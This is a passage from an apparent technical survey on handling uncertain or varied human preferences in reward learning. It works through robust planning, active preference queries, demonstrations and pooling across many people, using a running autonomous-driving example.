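With the unequal chances, choosing by expected reward gives Cautious, while choosing by the worst case gives Balanced, which is faster and leaves a smaller safety margin. Guarding against a wrong reward therefore doesn't always mean driving more cautiously. The worst case here is that A is stuck in a slow car, not that the car crashes. A designer worried about crashes has to address them directly, for example with a hard minimum on the safety margin.

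Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning to keep their robot off the lava. They sampled sets of weights from the posterior and looked for the route that scored best under the worst weights in the sample. They compared picking the worst weights once for the whole route with picking them afresh at every step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic. In a car, it could assume A's impatience on the motorway and B's fear of collisions in the village, although no passenger has both. It still did better in their tests, probably because a small sample may not contain any single set of weights that is bad for every kind of terrain.

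Another weakness of worst-case planning, which expected reward does not share, is that its choice can depend on where the designer sets zero. If the designer measures every style relative to Cautious, Brisk scores +0.30 for A and −0.20 for B and C, Balanced scores +0.16, −0.08 and −0.05, and Cautious scores 0 for everyone. Worst-case planning now selects Cautious, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the designer measures relative to Brisk instead, it selects Brisk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that whichever option the designer sets to zero will win unless another option beats it under every possible set of weights.

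They tried several zero points. The average feature values from the designer's test environment worked best, perhaps because the new maps were similar to the old one. Using the robot's starting position as zero makes the robot tend to stay put when unsure. That may be fine for a robot on a lawn, but a car should not stop in the middle of a motorway.

### Limiting regret

Regret avoids the zero-point problem because it compares styles under the same weights, so any shift in the scale cancels out. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Among the three driving styles, that is Balanced. Whoever the passenger is, no other style would score more than 0.14 higher.

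To find such a policy in a larger problem, their program proposes a policy, then searches for the reward function and rival policy that make the proposal look worst. It adds that case to a list, proposes a new policy that copes with every case on the list, and repeats the process until the search finds nothing worse. This adversarial search is the slow part, so they also use a faster approximation.

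The same calculation helps to choose questions. Regan and Boutilier ask people yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for an action is above some level, and choose questions whose answers could reduce the largest regret. In the driving example, asking "Brisk or Cautious?" reduces the largest regret from 0.14 to zero whichever answer the passenger gives. Asking "Do you care more about safety than comfort?" might not reduce it at all, because A and B would both say yes.

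The largest regret can be calculated from a list or range of possible rewards, without the probabilities an average requires. This is useful when the designer has no basis for estimating those probabilities, but it wastes information when the designer does. If only one passenger in a thousand were like A, the rule would still choose Balanced, and nearly every passenger would get a worse ride for the sake of a few.

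### Averaging over the bad cases

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) presents BROIL, a method that compromises between the average and the worst case. It uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. With α set to 0.9, CVaR is the average score over the worst 10% of possibilities.

A simpler measure, value at risk, is the score at the edge of that worst 10%, and it ignores how low scores fall within it. With chances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the value at risk for Cautious is 0.73, which is C's score. A makes up exactly the worst tenth, so its score doesn't affect this figure. The CVaR for Cautious is 0.47, which is A's score.

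BROIL chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (average score) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR)

where λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 it is ordinary expected reward, and at λ = 0 only the bad cases count. In the driving example with α = 0.9, Cautious scores 0.722λ + 0.47(1 − λ) and Balanced scores 0.675λ + 0.63(1 − λ). They tie when λ is about 0.77. Above that the car drives Cautious, and below it Balanced.

Brown and colleagues turn the problem into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. They report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movement and to settings where the system does not know how its actions will affect the world.

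One example is a factory that has to decide when to replace machine parts. The cost of doing nothing is usually low but could be very high, especially for old machines. The best policy never replaces anything at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. At values of λ in between, the best policy gives up a little average performance for a large improvement in the bad cases.

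The policy for the younger machines is random, and randomness can help the car too. In this case, protecting against a wrong reward calls for some faster driving, because driving Brisk on about one ride in six and Balanced on the rest would raise the worst operator's average score from 0.63 to about 0.65.

In another example, a robot is given a demonstration that crosses only white squares, then has to plan from a position where the shortest route crosses red ones. BROIL can define a safe route in two risk-averse ways. If it uses only the bad-case score, the robot takes a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too. If it uses the bad-case score relative to the demonstrator's, the robot avoids red entirely.

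"Risk-averse" can also refer to caution about chance events, such as a skid, rather than about the reward. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) learns the reward from unreliable human preferences and uses CVaR to guard against bad chance outcomes, but its planner uses the most favourable reward that fits those preferences. A designer who needs protection against wrong reward weights therefore can't assume that a system described as risk-averse provides it.

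### When two sources conflict

All of these methods need a believable set of possible rewards to start from, which is hard to get when the evidence conflicts. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Software infers with high confidence that she prefers toast if it learns from her words, but cake if it learns from her behaviour.

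The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their probabilities. But if each source gives almost no probability to the rewards the other favors, every possible reward gets a tiny probability, and rescaling these to sum to 1 can produce nonsense. When sources conflict this much, at least one rests on a bad assumption, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the system become less certain than trust one source over the other.

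Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) simulates how a system would behave under each of two rewards, mixes the two kinds of behaviour in a random proportion, and finds a reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution of rewards. Following any reward in the distribution is provably no worse than following the worse of the two original rewards. If both original rewards lead to the same amount of some feature, so does every reward in the distribution.

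In a simulated kitchen, one reward favours cake and the other toast. Both need dough, so the robot should make dough and then wait for more information. MIRD was among the methods least likely to let the stronger reward determine the robot's behaviour, although the robot occasionally did nothing when it should have made dough.

A variant, MIRD-IF, allows each feature's weight to come from either source. Suppose both sources also mildly favour pasta, which needs flour rather than dough. If one source is right about everything, the robot should make dough, as MIRD does. But if each source is wrong about its favourite, pasta would be best and the robot should save the flour, as MIRD-IF does. The designer has to decide which kind of mistake is more likely.

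Because MIRD stays between two kinds of behaviour, it can also miss a compromise that is better than any mixture of them. In the driving example, suppose one source gives A's weights for a passenger and another gives B's. Every reward MIRD produces will lead to Brisk, Cautious or a mixture of the two, and never to Balanced. An even mixture has the same average speed and safety margin as Balanced but less comfort, 0.6 instead of 0.7.

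### Ranges of weights

A designer may know the weights only roughly. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021) give each weight a range and compute a plan that can permit several actions at the same point.

The main example is a rescue robot that must reach a victim by a short route while avoiding fires. The weight on distance can range from 0.2 to 0.7 and the weight on risk from 0.5 to 0.9. Because the two must sum to 1, the distance weight can only be between 0.2 and 0.5. With a distance weight of 0.2, the best route has an expected length of 8.89 road blocks and passes no fires. With a weight of 0.5, it is 6.66 blocks and passes 1.12 fires on average. The plan permits both routes and excludes a third that is shorter but riskier. If fire blocks a road, the robot can switch to the other permitted route without asking anyone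 about its priorities again.

Chen and colleagues write that the method can handle models with more than a million states, but the largest model in their results has 113,901. The program solved that model in under a minute, but after an hour it had not solved a model of cooperating sensors with only 12,475 states, so the number of states isn't the only difficulty.

They also ran an online study with 100 people. Each person gave their preferences about distance, risk and collecting packages in four ways: typing in percentages, rating each goal, comparing goals by name and comparing routes. The spread of the four results gave that person's ranges. Participants then chose between a plan based on their ranges and an arbitrary plan that went against those ranges, and they chose the plan based on their ranges 63% of the time. Participants found plans with several permitted routes more informative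 than single routes in 71% of comparisons and more satisfying in 56%, but did not significantly prefer them overall.

The 63% is not very impressive, because the alternative was a plan that ignored what the person had said. A comparison with a plan based on a single best guess at the person's weights would have shown whether the ranges help. The ranges also reflect one person's inconsistency across four questionnaires, not differences between people.

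Ranges that cover several people can be too wide to be useful. To include A, B and C, the speed weight must range from 0.2 to 0.7, safety from 0.2 to 0.6 and comfort from 0.1 to 0.5. Each of the three styles is best for some weights in those ranges, even Balanced, which none of the three people ranks first, so the ranges don't rule out any style. Ranges that cover only B and C rule out every style except Cautious.

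### Does this lead to paralysis, or only move the choice?

A system that avoids whatever it is unsure about may do very little. Brown and colleagues mention a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) presents a method that reduces the value of an action when the system's own estimates disagree or when simulated annotators disagree. In a grid containing traps that gave a misleading reward, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. The average reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha calls this drop intentional, because most of the original reward came from the traps. But reaching the goal earned a reward of 10, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the system often failed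 to reach it.

Treating annotators' disagreement as a sign of unreliable reward also confuses differences in preference with error. A and B disagree about Brisk because they want different things, and A's high score for it is reliable. A car that marked down every style people disagreed about would tend to choose Balanced even when A was riding alone.

Paralysis is avoidable, though, because it tends to come from particular design choices, such as treating standing still as the zero point or giving the bad cases all the weight. In the driving example, worst-case planning and regret both keep the car moving, and faster than expected reward does with the unequal chances. A system that can ask a question also doesn't have to stay cautious for long.

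The other complaint, which is largely true, is that the designer still has to choose a risk setting instead of a set of weights. With the unequal chances, CVaR selects Balanced if it averages over the worst 10% of possibilities, but Cautious, by 0.684 to 0.670, if it averages over the worst half. Brown and colleagues leave the risk tolerance to the user and warn that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

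The designer could try to learn the setting from people's choices. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) notes that risk-averse planners usually ignore the person's own attitude to risk, and proposes inferring it along with the reward. But this attitude concerns uncertain outcomes, such as a route that is usually fast but sometimes jammed. It may not apply to the risk that the car has misjudged what its passenger wants, and A, B and C could disagree about that risk too.

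Even so, a risk setting can be easier to agree on than weights, because a wide range of settings may lead to the same behaviour. With α at 0.9, every λ from 0 to about 0.77 gives the Balanced style. Two operators who set λ at 0.2 and 0.7 would therefore choose the same style for the car, despite having quite different views about risk.

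## How can one person's trade-offs be inferred?

Few people could state their weights as numbers, so software has to infer them from what people do. The usual approach is to assume a rule for how someone with given weights behaves, then run the rule backwards. Weights that would have made the observed behaviour likely become more probable, and other weights become less probable. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

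new probability of w ∝ (chance that someone with weights w would do this) × (old probability of w)

The results are then rescaled to sum to 1. If the assumed rule for how people choose is wrong, the weights will be wrong too.

### Learning from one answer

For choices between two options, the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If the options have rewards R₁ and R₂, then

P(person chooses option 1) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

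The rewards affect the person's choice only through the difference between them. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost never make a mistake unless the options are nearly equal.

Suppose a passenger is equally likely to be A, B or C, and the car asks "Brisk or Cautious?" With β = 10, the model gives these figures:

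| Operator | Brisk's score minus Cautious's | Chance of answering "Brisk" | Probability after "Brisk" | Probability after "Cautious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| B | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

If the answer is "Brisk", A's probability is 0.95 divided by the sum of the three chances, 0.95 + 0.12 + 0.12, which is about 0.80. A isn't certain because B and C would each say "Brisk" by mistake about one time in eight.

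The choice of β matters a lot. The same answer would raise A's probability to only 0.50 with β = 3, but to 0.995 with β = 30. A designer can roughly estimate β by repeating questions and checking how often the answers change. If β is 10, B would contradict their earlier answer to this question about 21% of the time.

B and C stay tied whichever answer the passenger gives. Both favor Cautious by 0.20, so the model predicts the same answer probabilities for both, and repeating the question would not separate them. To separate them, the car needs to ask a question that trades safety margin against comfort.

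### Demonstrations, corrections and written rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, such as a recording of someone driving. Each demonstration is a trajectory, the sequence of positions and actions over a stretch of road. The maximum-entropy model treats it as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have driven:

P(ξ | w) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR(ξ′))

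Here ξ is the trajectory the person drove, and the sum runs over every possible trajectory ξ′. With only two possible trajectories, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

If Brisk, Balanced and Cautious were the only ways to drive, a passenger who took the wheel and drove Brisk would raise A's probability from 1/3 to 0.83, slightly more than the 0.80 from the question, because the driver has also rejected Balanced. A real road allows too many trajectories to add up, so software approximates the sum.

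*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the same formula covers many other kinds of behaviour. To use it, a designer specifies the options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour that each option stands for. Each option has to be linked to robot behaviour because the reward function scores robot behaviour and cannot directly score a push or a sentence.

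| What the person does | Options they chose from | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The chosen clip |
| Demonstrates | Every trajectory they could have produced | The trajectory they produced |
| Pushes a moving robot arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward they might have written | What the robot does under that reward in the training environment |
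| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping there, as opposed to carrying on |

The row for written rewards refers to inverse reward design, described in the previous section. In the last row, a passenger who presses an emergency stop makes a comparison without being asked, showing that they prefer standing still to whatever the car was about to do.

Jeon and colleagues also explain why the exponential formula is reasonable. Suppose a person settles for choices that are good enough, which fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. The formula gives the one with maximum entropy, which is the pattern that assumes as little as possible beyond that average. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

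A person's options are easy to get wrong when nobody lists them. Someone stuck behind a lorry at 40 mph may want to go faster, but software that ignores the lorry will infer that they like driving at 40. Asking the person to choose between two options avoids this problem because they see both.

Different kinds of evidence can be combined by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own β. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the weights are fixed. Jeon and colleagues point out that the kind of feedback a person chooses is evidence too. A passenger who presses the emergency stop when they could have asked the car to slow down probably disliked the ride very much.

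Some methods keep only the set of weights that best explains the data. This is quicker to compute, but it discards the posterior that BROIL and other cautious planners need.

### Choosing what to ask

With three possible people, a designer can find a useful question by hand. If the weights could be anything, software has to search for one. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, introduced a method that creates each driving question from scratch. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the steps:

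1. Start with every set of weights in a ball of radius 1 equally likely. The ball fixes the scale, because doubling all the weights would not change which ride someone prefers.
2. Draw a sample of weights from the current distribution.
3. Search for a traffic situation and two ways of driving through it that are physically possible and whose answer should remove as much of the distribution as possible.
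4. Show the person both and record which they prefer.
5. Reduce the probability of weights that disagree with the answer, and return to step 2.

The quantity in step 3 is called volume removal. Because the person could give either answer, the method scores each question by the answer that would remove less volume. Each question cuts the ball with a plane through its centre, and the answer lowers the probability on one side.

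The method chooses each question without planning beyond it. Sadigh proves that, with three times as many questions as the best possible strategy, the method removes at least 95% of the volume that strategy would. The proof ignores sampling errors and the possibility that the search misses the best question.

The driving experiment used five features: staying on the road, keeping to a lane, driving near the speed limit, pointing along the road and avoiding another car. A simulated person with known weights answered the questions. Sadigh measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than the starting guess and 1 is a perfect match. The method did significantly better than choosing situations at random and, less clearly, better than picking the best question from a ready-made list.

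Sadigh then tested the method on people. Each person answered 10 questions to personalise a reference set of weights. They preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered ones, but most ended up with very similar weights. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) also reports closely matching preferences among ten people aged 18 to 53, who each answered 150 questions about a similar driving task. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving.

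The similar weights are weak evidence that people want the same trade-offs. Participants in the later study were told to aim for safe and efficient driving, and nearly everyone wants a car to stay on the road and avoid collisions. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator. None of the five features measured comfort directly, so two people who differed only over comfort would have looked alike no matter how many questions they answered.

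### Questions people can answer

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that volume removal favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, even when that is because the person cannot tell the options apart. They prove that showing the same ride twice gets the highest possible volume-removal score, although the answer reveals nothing.

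They propose choosing the question with the largest information gain:

information gain = (uncertainty about the answer now) − (average uncertainty if the weights were known)

The second term is large when even a person with settled weights would be unsure how to answer. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, so an either-or answer can supply at most one bit of information.

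The A, B and C example shows the difference. A ride called Roomy has values (0.6, 0.9, 0.4) for speed, safety margin and comfort, and one called Smooth has (0.6, 0.5, 0.8). The table again uses β = 10 and equal starting chances.

| Question | Chance of the less likely answer | Information gain as first question | Information gain after "Cautious" to the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk or Cautious? | 0.40 | **0.53 bits** | 0.07 bits |
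| Roomy or Smooth? | 0.42 | 0.14 bits | **0.21 bits** |
| Brisk or Brisk? | **0.50** | 0 bits | 0 bits |

For questions with two options, volume removal selects the one with the highest figure in the second column, which is "Brisk or Brisk?" Information gain selects "Brisk or Cautious?" first. If the passenger says "Cautious", the next question is "Roomy or Smooth?", which can break the tie between B and C. If the passenger then says "Roomy", B would be at 0.71 and C at 0.26.

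Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a mixed order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they could also tell the options apart more often with these questions, and they preferred the behaviour learned from them.

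Adding an "about equal" button helped both methods with simulated users and reduced the number of wrong answers. Information gain still learned faster than volume removal. The button stops volume removal from treating two identical rides as an ideal question, because everyone can now answer "about equal".

Information gain can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer gives each question a penalty, based for example on how long it takes to answer, and the system stops when no remaining question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. The designer has to choose these penalties and express them in the same units as the information.

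Choosing questions by information gain can still waste some of them. The designer would ask "Roomy or Smooth?" even if B and C would both get Cautious, but would not ask it under Regan and Boutilier's regret-based method. Information gain is more useful when the designer doesn't yet know what choices the car will face.

### Starting from a demonstration

Learning from comparisons is slow partly because the first few have to narrow down a huge range of weights. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduces DemPref, which uses inverse reinforcement learning to turn one or more demonstrations into a rough distribution over the weights, then refines it with comparisons. The Stanford AI Lab, where the work was done, describes comparisons as more accurate than demonstrations but less informative.

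Bıyık and colleagues tested DemPref with simulated users. With one demonstration and 10 questions, it was as accurate as comparisons alone were after 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a robot arm task, so the demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 questions.

Using three demonstrations instead of one helped with the landing and early in the driving task, but slowed learning with the robot arm. Bıyık and colleagues' explanation is that good demonstrations are harder to give with the arm, so the extra ones made the system more confident in the wrong weights.

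The demonstration should come before the questions. It contains the same information whenever the person gives it, but if it comes first, the system can use it to choose better questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse if the system chooses questions by information gain. In their simulations, the benefit was consistent but small. Jeon and colleagues, whose system could choose the type of feedback, also found that demonstrations were best early and comparisons later.

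People often drive differently from how they want to be driven, so the first demonstration may be misleading when the person will be a passenger. Suppose B drives Brisk but wants Cautious as a passenger. The demonstration puts A at 0.83 and B at 0.09. If B then chooses Cautious over Brisk, A falls to 0.20 and B rises to 0.42. One answer corrects most of the error here, but several brisk demonstrations would take more answers to correct. The designer can also give demonstrations a lower β than comparisons, so that they count for less.

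DemPref has also been tried on a real robot arm. Fifteen people taught it to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. They rated the DemPref robot better at the task and said they would rather use DemPref again. Many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard. The robot that learned only from their demonstrations sometimes put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that it didn't try to reach the target.

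However, participants did not find DemPref easier to use. The software took about 45 seconds to create each question, so 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting. Each question depended on the previous answer, so the software could not prepare questions in advance. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* reduces the wait by producing questions ten at a time, but later questions in a batch cannot use the answers to earlier ones, and the method has to avoid putting near-duplicates in the same batch.

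Palan and colleagues also developed a version that keeps the demonstration as a third option. The person ranks it alongside two new trajectories, and their favourite goes into the next round. At least one option is therefore reasonably good, and a full ranking reveals more than a single choice. In simulation, this version needed fewer questions than standard DemPref.

### Inferring weights from emotions

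A passenger might prefer not to answer questions. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, instead infer the weights from scores of how the passenger feels during each trip. They assume that the passenger prefers whichever of two trips has the higher average score, so each pair of trips gives a comparison. They then use the Bradley-Terry model and Bayes' rule to estimate the weights from these comparisons. The system learns weights for speed, smooth acceleration and motion sickness, while the weight on collision risk stays fixed.

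All the passengers were simulated, and a formula generated their emotion scores. So the experiment did not test whether a camera or other sensor can read a real passenger's feelings, or whether those feelings are about the driving rather than something else, such as a phone call.

The experiment covered three passengers at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness (low, medium and high), which made nine cases. In each case, the system learned from 256 trips of up to a minute, more than four hours of driving, and then drove four test trips. The average emotion score was higher than with equal weights in seven of the nine cases, although in some of those seven, individual trips became worse.

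One passenger cared only about speed, and the system gave speed between 87% and 98% of the weight. The second passenger's score fell with acceleration and motion sickness and rose with speed. The formula was the same at every level of susceptibility to motion sickness, but the learned weight on sickness was 0.81 at low susceptibility, 0.65 at medium and 0.03 at high. Hard acceleration also causes sickness, so different sets of weights can explain the same comparisons. Mo and colleagues warn against reading the learned weights as the passenger's own.

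The third passenger enjoyed speed until motion sickness reached a threshold, then became extremely unhappy. At high susceptibility, one of the four test trips crossed the threshold for 7.75 seconds, and the average score across the four fell from 0.75 to −33.25. A weighted sum counts a little more sickness as only a little worse, so it poorly suits a passenger with a sharp limit. The system would need a separate rule to keep sickness below the threshold.

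Using more features did not help much either. The system with all three features had the best average score in only one of the nine cases. The version without motion sickness came first in four cases, as did the version without acceleration.

### Effort, information and safety

No source of evidence is best in every respect. For a car, they compare roughly as follows:

| Source | Effort for the person | Information | Safety of collection |
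|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Low for drivers, high for anyone steering a robot arm | A lot, but about how they drive | Normal driving risk |
| Comparisons of clips | Low per question, but many questions | At most one bit per answer | No physical risk |
| Corrections | Low | Mostly about the moment of the correction | The car is already doing something the person dislikes |
| Written rewards | High, and needs an engineer | Reliable only in the training environment | Safe in simulation |
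| Emotion scores | Almost none | One comparison per pair of trips | The passenger has to sit through the worse trips |

Comparisons have an important advantage for safety because a simulator can show people a near miss or a choice between two bad outcomes. Ordinary driving data hardly ever contain such events, and nobody should stage them on a road. The same applies to aircraft collision avoidance. But people find it hard to judge comfort from a clip, as Helou and colleagues noted about their own dataset. A designer could learn about safety margins from clips, and about braking and cornering from real rides kept within safe limits.

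Jeon and colleagues caution that letting users reshape the reward takes control away from designers, who may need to set such limits in advance for something as dangerous as a car. Mo and colleagues fixed the weight on collision risk and added a separate safety check that could override the planned driving. There were no collisions in the main experiment, but safety still varied with the passenger. For the highly susceptible passenger who cared only about speed, the car came within 1.55 seconds of a predicted collision on an average test trip, compared with 2.7 to 4.5 seconds in the other eight cases.

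## How can a system learn from many people without blending them together?

The methods in the previous section turn one person's answers into one set of weights. A designer with answers from many riders could combine them and fit a single reward as if they all came from one person, a shortcut called pooling.

### What pooling does

A prefers Brisk by 0.30, and B prefers Cautious by 0.20. Suppose each gives half of the answers to "Brisk or Cautious?", both with β = 10. A picks Brisk 95% of the time and B picks it 12% of the time, so about 54% of the answers favour Brisk. A single person who found the two rides almost equal would produce the same split, so a pooled Bradley-Terry fit estimates that Brisk is better by about 0.014. The true average difference is 0.05, and neither A nor B is close to indifferent.

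Pooling can also change the order of the options. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people differ in ways the model does not observe, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, a score from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited answers about randomly chosen pairs and a reward function that can give each option its own score.

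The table shows what this means if A, B and C each supply a third of the answers.

| Policy | Average reward | Borda count with no errors | Borda count with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 0.620 | 0.33 | 0.401 |
| Balanced | **0.663** | 0.50 | **0.551** |
| Cautious | 0.653 | **0.67** | 0.548 |

If nobody makes mistakes, the pooled reward ranks Cautious first, although Balanced has the higher average. B and C prefer Cautious to the other two styles, so it wins two-thirds of its comparisons. An error-free answer shows which ride someone prefers but not by how much, so A's strong dislike of Cautious counts no more than C's slight preference for it.

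Errors restore some of that information. With β = 10, C picks Balanced over Cautious 38% of the time because C is nearly indifferent between them, while A picks Balanced 83% of the time. Balanced then ranks slightly ahead. More reliable answers can therefore move the pooled ranking further from the average.

The pooled ranking also depends on which other options are in the data. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. Option b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everybody. Option a has the highest average and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But b beats c by 90 to 10, so b ranks first, with a Borda count of 0.65 to a's 0.60. Without c, option a would rank first. So a designer who adds a few unpopular driving styles to the clips could change which of the good styles ranks first.

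Respondents can take advantage of this. Suppose 40% of them share A's preferences, the rest share B's or C's, and nobody makes mistakes. Honest answers give Cautious a Borda count of 0.6 and Balanced 0.5. If those who share A's preferences pretend to prefer Balanced to Brisk, Balanced rises to 0.7 and wins, which suits them better than a win for Cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that pooled training gives people this incentive to misreport. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers end up with a voting rule such as Borda count even when they never meant to choose one.

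Pooling does rank options by their average reward if people's departures from that average are independent across options and follow the same distribution. Random slips may meet these conditions, but differences in people's weights generally don't, because someone who likes Brisk more than most people do will tend to like Cautious less.

No method can always recover the average value people place on an option from pooled comparisons, even if those comparisons are error-free. Suppose half of a population values an option at 3 and half at −1, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The votes split evenly, but the option has the higher average value. If the values are 1 and −3 instead, the votes still split evenly, but the alternative has the higher average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the problem to larger sets of options by constructing data that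 look exactly like indifference although one option has the highest average reward.

### Learning how much opinion varies

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of a single score. In the simpler version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and

P(option 1 wins) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

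where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. The other version learns a probability for each of ten evenly spaced reward levels.

A designer can then calculate r², the share of the variation in reward that comes from the options. The rest comes from factors missing from the model's input, such as who answered. For the scores of A, B and C, r² is only 0.03. The standard deviation between people is 0.11 for Brisk and 0.13 for Cautious, but 0.02 for Balanced. A designer could see from these figures that people disagree about the two extreme styles but hardly at all about the middle one.

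Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the method on reward models for a chatbot. Half of the labels recorded which response was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, but the models had no information about which standard each label used. For the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value correctly indicated that the combined labels followed two different standards.

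They also ranked responses by the bottom 1% of each distribution, which penalises responses that score badly by either standard. With this ranking, the ten-level version scored the harmful response higher 13% of the time on prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 25% for ordinary pooling. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for ordinary pooling.

Comparisons cannot determine the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves the formula's answer unchanged. (This does not affect r², since both parts of the ratio grow equally.) *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that people's judgements of single options against two fixed standards would resolve this ambiguity. For a car, people might be asked "Is this ride acceptable?" and "Is this ride excellent?"

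A more serious limitation for a car is that the method describes people as a group, not the individual passenger. It treats the rewards for Brisk and Cautious as independent, so it cannot show that the people who like one dislike the other. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) object in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that it cannot accurately predict any particular person's reward. To make that prediction, a system has to track which answers came from the same person.

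### One model per person, and a shared starting point

The most direct way to avoid blending people is to fit a separate reward to each person, so that nobody's answers affect anyone else's ride. But the comparison methods in the previous section needed about ten to several dozen answers per person, and the system would have to learn each new rider's reward from scratch, even if it had already served thousands of similar people.

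Hierarchical Bayesian models reduce this cost. They assume that each person's weights come from a population distribution, often a bell curve, and they estimate the population and the individuals together. The population then serves as the starting assumption about each new rider. In a simple case, if the population has average m and standard deviation s, and a rider's own answers suggest a weight x with standard error e, then

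estimate = kx + (1 − k)m, where k = s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose A's first few answers suggest a speed weight of 0.7, with a standard error of 0.2. In a varied fleet, where riders' weights average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, k is 0.5 and the estimate for A is 0.55. If most riders are like B and C, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, k is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.30. The ranking flips at 0.4, so the car wrongly ranks Cautious above Brisk for A. About four times as many answers would reduce the standard error to 0.1 and raise the estimate to 0.45, which puts Brisk back above Cautious.

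The pull towards the average helps typical riders, because it corrects mistakes in their first answers. Unusual riders have to give more answers before the system's estimate matches their preferences. A bell curve also fits badly if people come in distinct types. In a fleet split evenly between A and B, the curve would peak at a speed weight of 0.45, which matches neither type.

### Sorting people into groups

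A mixture model suits distinct types better. It assumes that each person belongs to one of several groups, each with its own weights. The designer doesn't know the weights or who belongs where, and would need either one to work out the other. Expectation-maximisation gets around this by starting from a guess and alternating between two steps:

1. Using the current weights for each group, calculate the probability that each person belongs to each group.
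2. Refit each group's weights to everyone's answers, counting each person in proportion to their probability of belonging.

For example, suppose the current weights for two equally common groups match A's and B's. Someone who answers "Brisk" three times and "Cautious" once has a 96% chance of belonging to A's group. The next step gives each of that person's answers 96% weight in A's group and 4% in B's. These steps never make the overall fit worse, but they can get stuck on a poor grouping, so trying several starting guesses is sensible.

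This calculation uses four answers from the same person. Often the designer has only single, anonymous answers and cannot tell real disagreement from error. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) address this by asking each respondent to rank several options, since the whole ranking comes from one person even if it is anonymous.

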